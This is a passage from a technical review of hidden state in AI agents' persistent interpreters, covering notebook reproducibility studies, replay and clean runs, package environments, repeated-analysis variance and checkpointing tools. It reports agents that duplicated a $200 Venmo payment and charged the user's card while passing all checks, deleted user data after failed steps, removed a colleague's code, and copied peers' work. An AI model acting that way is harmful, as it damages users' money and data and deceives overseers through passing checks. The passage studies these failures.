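Step 2:   sample = random.sample(range(10_000), 100)
```

If step 1 sets the random seed and step 2 draws a sample, running step 2 twice, perhaps because a later line in it failed, produces a second sample that differs from the first. The result reported from the session comes from the second sample, while a clean run of the final code draws the first. Both samples are valid, but the seed in the script no longer identifies the data behind the reported result. Putting the seed and the draw in the same step avoids the problem.

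### Leftover files and background processes

Files can carry an error into a new interpreter. This line adds a score to a results file:

```
with open("results.csv", "a") as f:
    f.write("model_a,0.91\n")
```

Writing to a file in mode `"a"` adds to its existing contents, so a second execution leaves two rows for the same model, and an average over the file counts that model twice. This also happens in a stateless runtime if the file persists between steps.

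A background process can keep running old code after the agent has corrected the file it came from:

```
Step 1:   import subprocess
          subprocess.Popen(["python", "app.py"])    # web server on port 8000
Step 2:   # the agent corrects app.py, then starts it again
          subprocess.Popen(["python", "app.py"])    # exits: port 8000 is taken
```

If an old server still holds the port after the agent corrects the code, the agent's next test request reaches the uncorrected program. The agent may decide that its correction didn't work and start changing code that was already right. It may also accept broken code if a test passes only because an old process is still providing a service that the final code never starts.

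### What reruns of human notebooks found

Most of the evidence on hidden state comes from notebooks written by people. A person can run the cells in any order, edit a cell after running it, or delete a cell whose effects remain in memory.

*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run 863,878 of them. Only 24.11% ran without an error, and 4.03% gave the same results as the saved outputs. Jupyter numbers each execution, which gives some clues to how people had worked. Among the notebooks whose numbering gave one clear order, 36.36% had cells out of sequence and 76.90% had gaps in the numbering. A gap means that someone ran code that is no longer there or ran a cell more than once. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a gap shows only that hidden state is possible,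 since the missing execution may have changed nothing.

The well-known 4% figure depends on two choices that a contributor to Jupyter's community forum criticised. Pimentel and colleagues followed the recorded execution order, whereas the contributor would have restarted the notebook and run it from top to bottom. Pimentel and colleagues also required outputs to match exactly, so a different printed time or memory address could make a notebook fail even if its findings were unchanged.

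In *Restoring Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2020) tested Osiris, a tool that works out which cells depend on which, tries the possible orders, reduces the effect of random functions and compares outputs more flexibly. It reproduced 1,180 of 1,435 notebooks, or 82.23%. All 1,435 could run without errors, so the comparable figure from the earlier study is 16.7%, not 4.03%. The improvement reflects both looser matching and the search for an order that works, and finding such an order doesn't prove that the author used it. Cell order is only one of the eight causes of failure they identified, which also include random numbers, dates, web data and differences in how machines print decimals.

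Two later studies looked more closely at why notebooks fail. Nguyen and colleagues ran 42,546 notebooks from GitHub projects with at least four stars, and 34,659 failed. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) collected the code behind papers published in *Nature* in 2024. They tried to run 19 notebooks by hand, spending up to an hour on errors beyond the basic setup. Two reproduced fully, and another two remained undecided.

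The table gives the main causes of failure as shares of all the notebooks that each team tried to run.

| Study | Notebooks | Package problems | Missing files | Undefined names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 | 29.2% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 | 55.2% | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Kashiwa and colleagues | 19 | 4 notebooks | 11 notebooks | None reported |

Missing packages and files account for most of the known failures, but they can break a script that has never had hidden state. An undefined name is a better sign of hidden state, because the author's session may have held a variable that the saved code no longer creates. However, some of the undefined names that Pimentel and colleagues found may have occurred because they left out cells with no recorded execution.

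Nguyen and colleagues classify 78.7% of the failed notebooks as restorable, meaning that they might run with the right packages, files or definitions. They used a language model to find packages and invent input data, but got only 5.4% of the failed notebooks to run completely. They probably also undercounted undefined names, because a notebook stops at its first error. They installed the missing packages for only 3,760 of the 23,476 notebooks that lacked one, so later errors in the rest went undetected.

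More importantly, counts of crashes miss errors like the doubled discount, which crashes neither the session nor the clean run. Notebooks with such errors would be among the 173,487 that Pimentel and colleagues ran to the end but whose outputs didn't match the saved ones. But that group also includes notebooks that print the date or draw random numbers without a seed, and the study doesn't separate these from notebooks with errors.

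Freund and colleagues come closer to measuring silent errors. In 61 notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle, they flagged 203 cells that might not be safe to rerun. For 62% of these cells, rerunning the cell and those below it, or an earlier cell that used the same data, changed a visible output. For another 21%, it changed the notebook's state but no visible output. This shows that code that is unsafe to rerun is common, but not that it led to wrong published results. Some newer notebook designs, such as *Plainbook* (2026), avoid the problem by starting every cell from the state that the previous cell produced.

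### Does a linear history protect agents?

An agent usually can't delete a cell or insert one above its earlier work, so its history is linear. Mao and colleagues expect hidden state to cause fewer problems for agents than for people, because the model can read everything that happened, in order, before choosing its next action.

The argument is right about several of the mechanisms above. The old tax rate, the first version of `clean` and the failed discount would all still be in the transcript, so in principle the model could work out the current state from them without inspecting it. Ran and colleagues asked models to change ordinary Python values, custom objects and data tables, then checked the results directly in the interpreter. The models scored between 96.5% and 100%. This gives the argument some support, but following an instruction to change a variable is easier than noticing a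 change that a failed step has left behind.

Mao and colleagues did not measure the effect of a linear history on hidden state. Measuring it directly would require running the final code from many agent sessions from a clean state with the same inputs, then tracing each difference to its cause. Replaying the sessions, which the next section covers, wouldn't be enough, because a replay can repeat the same wrong answer. None of the agent studies below makes the full comparison for variables in an interpreter, but they test conditions the argument depends on.

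#### Partly executed steps

The transcript of the price example contains enough information to avoid the mistake. The error message identifies the `print` line, so the loop above it must have finished, but agents may not make that inference.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied a similar situation in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, where the leftover changes are in the apps' databases instead of in variables. For example, a block of code may add an item to a shopping cart and create an address, then fail while placing the order. In 13,988 recorded runs, they found 1,897 blocks that failed after changing something in an app. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code in a way that repeated the earlier changes.

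Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so Trofimov and Novikov examined 200 cases. They re-executed each one and saved the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed a partial execution in 145 cases and could determine whether the agent then did harm in 143 of those. The agent did harm in 30. After weighting for how they chose the sample, they estimate a harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. In 20 of the 30 cases the agent duplicated something, as in the price example. In the others it deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The agent had not repaired the damage by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases.

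Most of these runs used models that are now old. The unweighted rate was 29.5% for models from before 2025 and 14.6% for those from 2025 and 2026, but 86 of the 100 newer cases came from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about current leading models.

A pilot test with gpt-oss-20b suggests that a model benefits from a linear history only if it recognises that its new code repeats something it has already done. Trofimov and Novikov asked the model to label each operation with an identifier, so that the system could detect a repeat and return the stored result. But the model often gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code. Harm followed in 5 of 17 cases with the identifiers and in 6 of 17 without them.

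Blocking every repeated call wouldn't work either, because some repeats are necessary. For instance, an agent that has emptied a cart may need to add the same product again. In 30 of the confirmed cases, a rule that matched calls by their content would have caught changes that the task required.

An agent changes a database through an explicit call that a monitor can record, but it can change an interpreter's state with an ordinary line such as `prices[i] *= 0.9`. These results make it likely that agents sometimes repeat such lines after an error, but they don't show how often this happens or how often it makes the final answer wrong.

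#### Effects that are never printed

Code can also change a variable without leaving any sign of the change in the transcript:

```
Step 1:   from helpers import highest
          daily = [200, 100, 300]
Step 2:   print(highest(daily))                     # 300
Step 3:   print("First day:", daily[0])             # First day: 100
```

Here `highest` sorts the list in place and returns the last item. Step 2 prints the correct answer but leaves the list in a different order. If the agent didn't write `highest` or read its source, the transcript doesn't show the change until step 3 prints the wrong price.

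Wang, Hernández López and colleagues gave three language models only the code of a notebook's executed cells, in order, and asked whether the next cell would crash and why. The test used 111 notebooks with a crash and corrected versions of the same notebooks. Adding a short summary of the variables in memory raised accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points, from 68.9% to 76.6% for GPT-5. In one notebook, GPT-5 needed the summary to see that a model trained on 58 columns was about to receive data with 53. The code didn't show this because both tables came from files. An agent can often get the same information by printing it, but it has to decide to do so.

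Output from outside services can be misleading as well as incomplete. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The first payment went through, but the app returned a server error. The agent would have received the same error if the payment had failed, so it couldn't tell from the transcript whether the money had been sent.

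In one run, the agent looked up its past payments before continuing. In another, it sent a coworker the same payment twice. The extra $200 emptied the balance, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's automatic checks.

#### Shortened transcripts

The linear-history argument also assumes that the model still has the whole history. In long sessions it often doesn't, because the harness has to drop or summarise parts of the history to fit the model's context. *ClawVM* (Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes agents that run for hours or days and repeat work or lose progress when the text they need is no longer in context.

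Shortening the transcript has no effect on the interpreter. Suppose the harness replaces the three steps of the price example with the summary "Applied the 10% discount and fixed a formatting error." The summary sounds accurate but omits that the loop ran twice. The agent is then much like someone reading a notebook after its author has deleted a cell. Printing `prices` would show 81, 162 and 243, but the agent couldn't tell that these were wrong without the original prices.

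Mehrotra and colleagues' tests of missing results don't show how often persistent variables mislead models, because the models they tested had none. To test the effect of hidden state, researchers would need to shorten the transcripts of agents whose variables persist, then compare the agents' answers with those from clean runs.

#### Changes by other processes

A transcript lists an agent's steps in order, but the state can also change between those steps. If an earlier step started a thread that updates exchange rates every minute, the same calculation can give two different totals even if the agent runs nothing in between. A colleague editing the same files can have a similar effect. An output that was correct when recorded may therefore be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

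In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents cope with changes during a task. They saved an agent's history and workspace partway through, made two copies, and changed something relevant in one, such as a file, a running process or the task's requirements. The agent then continued from each copy. They used 120 scenarios and made the change at nine points in each.

All 17 systems succeeded less often in the changed copies of the scenarios than in the unchanged copies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in the unchanged copies, at 67.35%, and succeeded in 24.79% of the changed ones. In one group of scenarios, the agent held evidence about an earlier state and had to check again before relying on it. No system succeeded in both copies of any of these scenarios. In another group, the change affected a process, lock, port or cache, and 16 of the 17 systems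 never succeeded in both copies of a scenario.

These drops overstate how often agents fail to notice a change. The changed copies could add requirements, such as preserving a colleague's work, and missing any one of them counted as failure. Agents also received some of the changes as messages, so the difficulty in those cases was acting on them. Huang and colleagues introduced every change deliberately, so the results don't show how often agents encounter such changes in normal use.

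One case shows how an agent can lose track of a change it has already seen. While GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in the web framework Django, a simulated colleague added a function to the code. The agent used the function at first, then removed it while finishing the fix. All 39 original tests still passed, and only a separate check for the colleague's work revealed the removal.

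## Re-running a recorded session

There are three ways to run an agent's work again, and each tests something different. A replay executes the recorded code, including failed steps, while a clean run executes only the final code. A repeat gives the agent the same task and lets it write new code. For the doubled discount, a replay gave the wrong total and a clean run gave the right one. A repeat could give either, depending on whether the agent makes the same mistake.

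| | What has to stay the same | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Starting state, recorded code, software, outside inputs | The record is enough to explain the result |
| Clean run | Final code, declared data, software | The result doesn't depend on anything left over from the session |
| Repeat | Task, data, model, harness, tools, time and memory limits | The result doesn't depend much on choices the agent makes differently each time |

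None of the three can show that the answer is right. If the final code contains a bug, a clean run reproduces the bug.

An agent that reproduces results by rerunning the original code may fail to reproduce them from a description of the methods. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published estimates of how immigration affects support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched all the numbers. With only a description of the methods, they exactly matched about 1% or fewer, though Claude Code still got the direction and statistical significance right for 68.6% of the estimates and Codex for 77.8%. Much of the difference came from details that the original article had left out, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for a missing income. Different interpretations of these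 details changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

Repeating an agent's session can also take far longer than re-running the code it produced. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found that choosing an analysis could take an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code.

Anyone comparing two runs also has to decide what counts as a match. The strictest test compares every character of the output. Looser tests compare the stored data, the numbers within a stated tolerance, the statistical method or only the conclusion. For computations that use randomness, *Failure modes*, part of an online tutorial on reproducible research, recommends requiring identical results with the same seed and results within a stated tolerance across different seeds.

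### Replaying failed runs in AppWorld

Liu and Lu measured how much the definition of a match matters. Of 147 recorded runs in AppWorld, the benchmark's checker had graded 71 as failures. They replayed all 71 by executing the recorded code unchanged in a new copy of AppWorld, without using a model.

Liu and Lu replayed every run twice under each of two conditions, which makes 284 attempts. In the first, they followed the declared settings and set the random seed once, at the start. In the second, they also reset the seed to the same value before each step. The table counts the runs whose replays matched the original both times.

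| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict alone | 70 | 70 |

On the strictest test, resetting the seed added 26 matches. Of the 29 runs that failed this test with a single seed, 25 first differed in printed text about when a login token would expire. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run despite the difference, 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original, and the other ran out of time.

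The tokens differ because AppWorld's login code uses the random-number generator to choose an expiry time. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both settings. Of the 30 runs with two or more logins, only 1 matched with a single seed, but 27 matched when the seed was reset, since repeated logins could then produce the same token. Every run that used more than one app was among these 30, so the counts can't separate the effect of repeated logins from that of a more complicated task.

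Resetting the seed before every step isn't a good general rule. Liu and Lu don't know whether the original software did this, and it would cause errors in other work. For example, an agent that needed a new random sample at each step would get the same one every time.

The remaining four mismatches with a single seed were more serious, because the printed output and verdict matched but the database changes didn't. Two lists of changes can differ in order and still produce the same data, so Liu and Lu compared the database rows. The rows differed in all four runs, in tables that included text messages and users' accounts. The verdicts still matched because the checker tests only what the task requires. Liu and Lu also compared only how many of its tests passed, not which ones.

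Two copies with matching rows can still behave differently afterwards, like the pair that stored different codes after the same password-reset request. Liu and Lu found a more practical difference between those two copies. The recorded run's 20 logins had all produced the same token in the copy with the repeated reset, but a different token each time in the other.

Liu and Lu logged out of the current session in both copies, then tried to add a playlist with the token from the first login. In the copy where all the logins shared one token, logging out had cancelled it, so the app rejected the request. The app added the playlist in the other copy, where the tokens differed and the first was still valid. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not have revealed this difference.

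When Liu and Lu exported the databases after the checker had run in the same process, full matches fell from 42 to 35 with a single seed and from 68 to 58 with the repeated reset. The checker had redirected the export to different copies of some databases, so the comparison used the wrong data. Saving the database changes before grading avoids the problem.

These figures come from one old version of AppWorld and from recordings made with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Liu and Lu found no mismatches in 12 runs from another benchmark, but they picked those runs to cover different tools, and most of the calls involved only files.

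A more important limit is that the replay runs fixed code. A live agent reads each output before it writes the next step, so a different token or error message could change what it does. The 24 runs that ended in the same state despite different text show only that the recorded code didn't depend on that text.

### What a seed does not fix

A seed makes one generator repeat its sequence, as long as the software still uses it in the same way. Python's `random.seed(7)`, for example, has no effect on NumPy, a numerical library with its own generator. When version 3.6.0 of the statistics language R changed the method behind its `sample()` function in 2019, scripts that set a seed began drawing different samples (see *Failure modes*).

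An upgrade can also change a result that involves no randomness:

```
sum([0.1] * 10)        # Python 3.11: 0.9999999999999999
                       # Python 3.12: 1.0
```

Python 3.12 adds decimals more accurately than earlier versions. The order of the additions matters as well, because computers round after each one:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3      # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)      # 0.6
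```

When a long sum runs on several processor cores or a graphics chip, they may combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so the total can vary between runs on the same machine. Different hardware may also group the operations differently. Usually only the last digits change, and it is enough to check that results match within a stated tolerance. But a tiny difference can matter at a cutoff. Python evaluates `0.1 + 0.2 <= 0.3` as false, so a filter that keeps values up to 0.3 would drop a row with that sum. For ordinary sums, Python's `math.fsum` gives the same total in any order.

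The order of items in a Python set can also change between runs, even when the random number generator is seeded. By default, Python hashes strings differently in each new process, so a script that takes the first ten names from a set may pick different people each time. Sorting the names first fixes this.

Setting a seed also does not control the clock or the network. Code that selects the last 30 days of data will select different rows tomorrow, and a web service may correct or delete its data. A clean run therefore needs the date and a saved copy of the data among its declared inputs.

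### Rebuilding the packages

A clean run also needs the right packages, and the list that an agent writes is often incomplete. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, compared three lists for each project: the packages the agent declared, those the package manager installed and those the program loaded when it ran. Their Python example declares a single package:

```
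Declared:    pandas
Installed:   pandas, numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata, six
```

Declaring only pandas installs six packages, because the package manager adds five others that pandas needs directly or indirectly. Even if the declaration specifies an exact version of pandas, the package manager can still install a newer NumPy next year. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every installed package.

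Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 small programming tasks in each of four languages: Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. They ran Claude Code on every task two more times, which brought the total to 1,000 projects. They ran each project in a new container with little more than the language's basic tools, and let the agent correct errors up to ten times.

The agent was prompted to declare every package, including indirect ones, with exact versions. But the number of installed packages averaged 2.06 times the number declared for Python, 3.97 times for Java and 11.4 times for JavaScript. In JavaScript, about 49% of the declared packages never loaded, and about 62% of the packages that did load were undeclared.

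The agents also chose different packages for the same task. Vangala and Malik measured agreement between two agents as the number of packages both declared divided by the number either declared. The lowest average was 7%, for Codex and Gemini in JavaScript. Claude Code attempted each task three times and never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts. In Python, its three attempts at a task declared an average of 5.5 different packages in total, of which only 0.2 appeared in all three. These comparisons ignore version numbers, so exact agreement would be even rarer.

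Programs that use different packages can still produce the same results. After corrections, at least 94% of projects ran successfully for every agent in every language. Some of the variation also came from unnecessary packages. On tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone, Claude Code declared an outside package about 92% of the time. But because the packages vary, asking an agent to write a program again is a poor way to recover its original environment, and the installed packages and versions must be saved when the program runs.

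The list of loaded packages covers only one execution, so it is no substitute. A package needed for an unusual option won't appear unless the test uses that option. The method also misses many C++ libraries because they are compiled into the program, so the C++ figures for unused packages are too high.

### How much repeated analyses differ

Repeated runs vary even when the task, data and settings are identical. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested six models on an analysis of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The code had to combine 12 yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed, and test whether departments that made more appointments had higher reappointment rates. The study ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature ten times. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words,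 but the estimates varied even at a temperature of zero.

Most of the differences arose in data preparation. Programs sorted tied records differently, so the appointment counted as a person's first varied. Some kept records with no department name, while others dropped them. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The models in this study wrote their code without seeing any output, so they couldn't check or correct these choices as an agent could.

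Agents with a persistent interpreter also get different results from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave such agents three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. One task used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Even among analyses that passed an AI audit, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The runs used four models and prompts that encouraged different conclusions, so the estimates varied more than they would if one setup were simply repeated.

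Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, show that the choice of measure can account for nearly all of the disagreement between agents. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points across all agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that chose the same measure. Re-running an agent's code could therefore reproduce its result exactly without settling whether volume had grown.

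Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. Of 35 Codex agents on the same task, 34 chose to count shares, and their estimates were much closer together only because of that common choice. All 150 Claude Code agents estimated the change with the same kind of trend regression, and none used an alternative that 58% of human research teams had chosen in an earlier study. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

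Written AI reviews hardly changed the spread of estimates either. When Gao and Xiao then showed the agents five top-rated reports, 87% of those measuring in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those measuring in shares switched to dollars. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents prompted with different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods.

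Repeated runs are informative only if they are independent, which depends partly on isolation. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs without isolated containers, agents found and copied each other's work. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published answer from their training instead of analysing the data.

The model may also change between repeats. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested agents on simulated investment returns. OpenAI offered two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, only under undated names, so a later run might use a different version. Liu therefore repeated the baseline tests. In the first runs, on 110 datasets with nothing to predict, Sol wrongly claimed that it could beat a simple average in 16% of datasets, and Terra in 44%. These rates were fairly stable in the new runs, at 20%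 for Sol and 41% for Terra.

How similar two repeats seem also depends on how closely they are compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran each of 19 tasks ten times, and agents scored 0.87 for consistency in the order of the tools they used but 0.69 for the arguments they passed to those tools. If repeats had to produce identical code, almost all would fail. Gunsilius and colleagues instead count two analyses as the same if they use the same statistical model, population and outcome and test the same hypothesis.

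They use this definition to check whether an agent chose its analysis because the result looked good. First, they run the agent's finished code on many random subsets of the data. They then ask the agent to start again on some subsets where that code gives a p-value at least as low as the original and on some where it gives a higher one. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. If u is the original p-value, and a_1 and a_0 are the shares of repeats that choose the same analysis in the two groups, the corrected value is:

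```
corrected p = u × a_1 / (u × a_1 + (1 − u) × a_0)
```

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.04 and chose the same analysis in 60% of the repeats where that analysis gave a result at least as favourable, but in only 25% of the others. The corrected value is about 0.09, so the finding is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the value would have stayed at 0.04. The correction assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that it chooses analyses in much the same way on the smaller datasets. In one application, GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search.

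### How compute limits change agent scores

A repeat on another machine may also give the agent a different amount of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tests the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The experiment used the same Claude model, harness and tasks, but varied the resources from a strict limit to no limit. With no limit, the score was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict limit, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

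As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, the system stopped fewer containers for using too much memory, but the score barely changed because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use methods that would otherwise have run out of memory. In one statistics task, the limit affected which approach could succeed. Some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exceeded the strict limit before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library.

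On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the limits on memory and agent time raised Terminal-Bench scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that had kept running out of time. Running several tasks at once could also slow an agent down, because the tasks shared a network connection and downloaded their packages more slowly.

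Scores vary between runs even when nobody deliberately changes the resources. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used for each task. A lead of two or three points in a single comparison could therefore be due to chance. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

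Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Readers can tell from the version number which old results are still usable. The first number changes when the tasks, tools or resources change, and agents must then run again. The second changes when only the grading changes, so the saved work can be regraded. A change in the third leaves existing results valid.

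## Saving, restoring and copying execution state

Replays and clean runs rebuild a session's state by executing code again. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state, so restoring it avoids that work. An agent can return to a checkpoint after a mistake (a rollback) or start several independent continuations from it (forks).

A checkpoint can restore a state, but it doesn't show how the state arose or whether it is correct. For example, a checkpoint saved after the doubled discount would restore the wrong prices.

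There are four common ways to make a checkpoint, and each leaves something out.

| Method | Saves | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Serializing variables | Python objects that have a stored form | Open connections, half-finished code, files, other processes |
| Checkpointing a process | The process's memory, threads and list of open files | The files' contents, data on other machines, often GPU memory |
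| Snapshotting a file system | Files and installed packages | Everything in memory |
| Snapshotting a virtual machine | All processes and the operating-system kernel, usually with the disk | Outside services and the far end of network connections |

### Serializing variables

Serialization turns an object into bytes that a program can store and later use to rebuild the object. Python programs usually do this with pickle. The simplest tools pickle every variable into one file and load the whole file to restore the earlier state.

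Some objects can't be pickled. A Python generator, for example, pauses partway through its code after each value it produces, and a database connection depends on a server that the file can't include. Other objects pickle without an error but are different when restored. *Kishu* (Li, Chockchowwat and colleagues, 2024) tested 146 classes of object from data-science libraries and found silent pickling errors in 12.

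Saving each variable separately causes another problem, because two variables can share an object:

```
a = [1, 2]
b = {"scores": a}        # b contains the same list
a.append(3)              # b["scores"] is now [1, 2, 3]
```

If the variables `a` and `b` refer to the same list and a tool saves them separately, each is restored with its own copy. Both copies have the right contents, but `a.append(4)` no longer changes `b`, so later code can give a different answer.

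Kishu, a checkpointing tool for Jupyter notebooks, groups variables that share objects and always saves or restores a group as a whole. It records which variable names each cell uses. Only groups containing those names can have changed, so Kishu checks them and saves the ones that did. It also stores the cell's code and records which groups the cell read, so its checkpoints, unlike most, contain some evidence of how the state arose. To return to an earlier state, Kishu loads only the groups that differ from the current state. If it couldn't save a group, it loads the inputs of the cell that made the group and reruns that cell.

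In one text-mining notebook, Kishu restored a deleted column in 0.4 seconds by reloading only a 1.4 MB table. Tools that reloaded the whole session took six seconds or more. Across eight notebooks, saving checkpoints took at most 15.5% of each notebook's running time. Kishu works best when the data is spread over many small groups. When Li and colleagues put ten 64 MB arrays in one list and changed a single array, Kishu had to save all ten.

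Rerunning a cell doesn't always recreate the original object. If an object has no stored copy and its value depends on chance, Kishu can't restore it exactly.

Rerunning code can also be faster than copying its results, even for objects that pickle correctly. *ElasticNotebook* (Li, Gor and colleagues, 2023) uses this to move a session to another machine. In its worked example, a notebook loads data and fits a model. The model takes 20 minutes to fit but is quick to copy. The data is slow to copy, but loading it again takes only three minutes.

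| Plan | Minutes to save and restore | Minutes to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun every cell | Over 30 | Over 30 |
| Copy every variable | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| Copy the model and plot, rerun the loading and split | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Copy the data, model and plot, rerun the split | 11.6 | 3.3 |

The third plan is best for moving a session while the user waits. The fourth is better if the user saves the session in the evening and wants a quick start the next morning.

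Both plans rerun the split, which is safe only if it gives the same result each time. If the split is random and has no fixed seed, the new test set will probably include rows that the copied model was trained on. The model's test score would then look better than it should.

### Checkpointing a process

CRIU, a Linux tool, copies a process's memory directly, along with its threads and list of open files. It doesn't need to serialize each Python object, so it can save a generator that is partway through running.

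CRIU doesn't copy the contents of a process's open files, so those files must be unchanged when the process resumes. In the Kishu tests, it failed on six classes that kept data on a GPU or used several processes, including objects from the distributed-computing systems Ray and Spark.

Saving a full memory dump after every cell took 94 GB for one notebook with 49 cells and 31 MB of data. CRIU can instead save only the pages (small blocks of memory) that have changed since the last dump. But Python scatters its objects across memory, so a small change to a list can affect many pages. To restore the process, CRIU has to combine pages from several dumps. Undoing a cell this way took up to 36 times as long as with Kishu.

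### Snapshotting files

Copying a folder takes longer the more it contains. Copy-on-write file systems avoid this by keeping the existing data fixed and writing later changes elsewhere, so a snapshot takes little time or space at first. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of 0.1 to 10 seconds for copying a folder and 10 to 100 milliseconds for a snapshot with the Linux storage systems Btrfs or LVM.

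Restoring files doesn't change the memory of running programs. In a persistent runtime, this can leave the interpreter out of step with its files:

```
Step 1:   import pandas as pd
          df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")             # 1,000 rows
          # the harness takes a snapshot of the files
Step 2:   df = df.dropna()                          # 900 rows
          df.to_csv("sales.csv", index=False)
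          # the harness restores the files
Step 3:   print(len(df), len(pd.read_csv("sales.csv")))    # 900 1000
```

The file again has 1,000 rows, but `df` still has 900. An agent that treats the restore as a complete undo will calculate its next total from the wrong table. Restoring only the process after step 2 would cause the opposite mismatch, with 1,000 rows in memory and 900 in the file.

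According to Dong and colleagues, some agent frameworks use Git to undo file edits, but this does not restore the memory of a long-running process in the sandbox. To recover the matching process state, the frameworks would have to restart the process and repeat every earlier action. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this took an average of 14.2 seconds, and copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

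### Snapshotting a virtual machine

A virtual-machine snapshot saves the operating-system kernel and every process in the machine, including background servers. Firecracker runs microVMs, small virtual machines with few virtual devices, built to start quickly. Its basic snapshot doesn't coordinate memory with the disk, so a complete checkpoint needs a matching disk snapshot. AWS saves both memory and disk in its Lambda MicroVMs service.

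A machine's snapshot can't include a server at the other end of a network connection. By the time the machine resumes, that server may have closed the connection or moved on to a later message. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to check connections after a restore and reopen them where necessary.

Whole-machine snapshots also do work that the agent may not need. E2B, a sandbox provider, says pausing a sandbox takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory. Saving only what has changed is faster, but Dong and colleagues still measured an average of 1.07 seconds per checkpoint on their own installation of E2B's software. A restore took 0.42 seconds, 61% of it spent waiting for the agent inside the resumed machine to respond.

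Providers can use less storage by making snapshots in layers. Brooker (2022) describes taking a snapshot of a machine after it boots, then starting the programming language's runtime and storing only what changed since the first snapshot.

### DeltaBox: faster rollback within one machine

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that search through many possible solutions. When fixing a bug, for example, such an agent tries a change, runs the tests, and may return to an earlier state to try something else. Their recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified each had 30 rounds and needed an average of 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. Between steps, only 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed.

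DeltaBox saves the state of files in a stack of layers. At each checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one for later changes. To restore a checkpoint, it switches back to that checkpoint's layers. Linux's layered file system normally can't change its layers once mounted, so Dong and colleagues modified it to switch layers while programs have files open.

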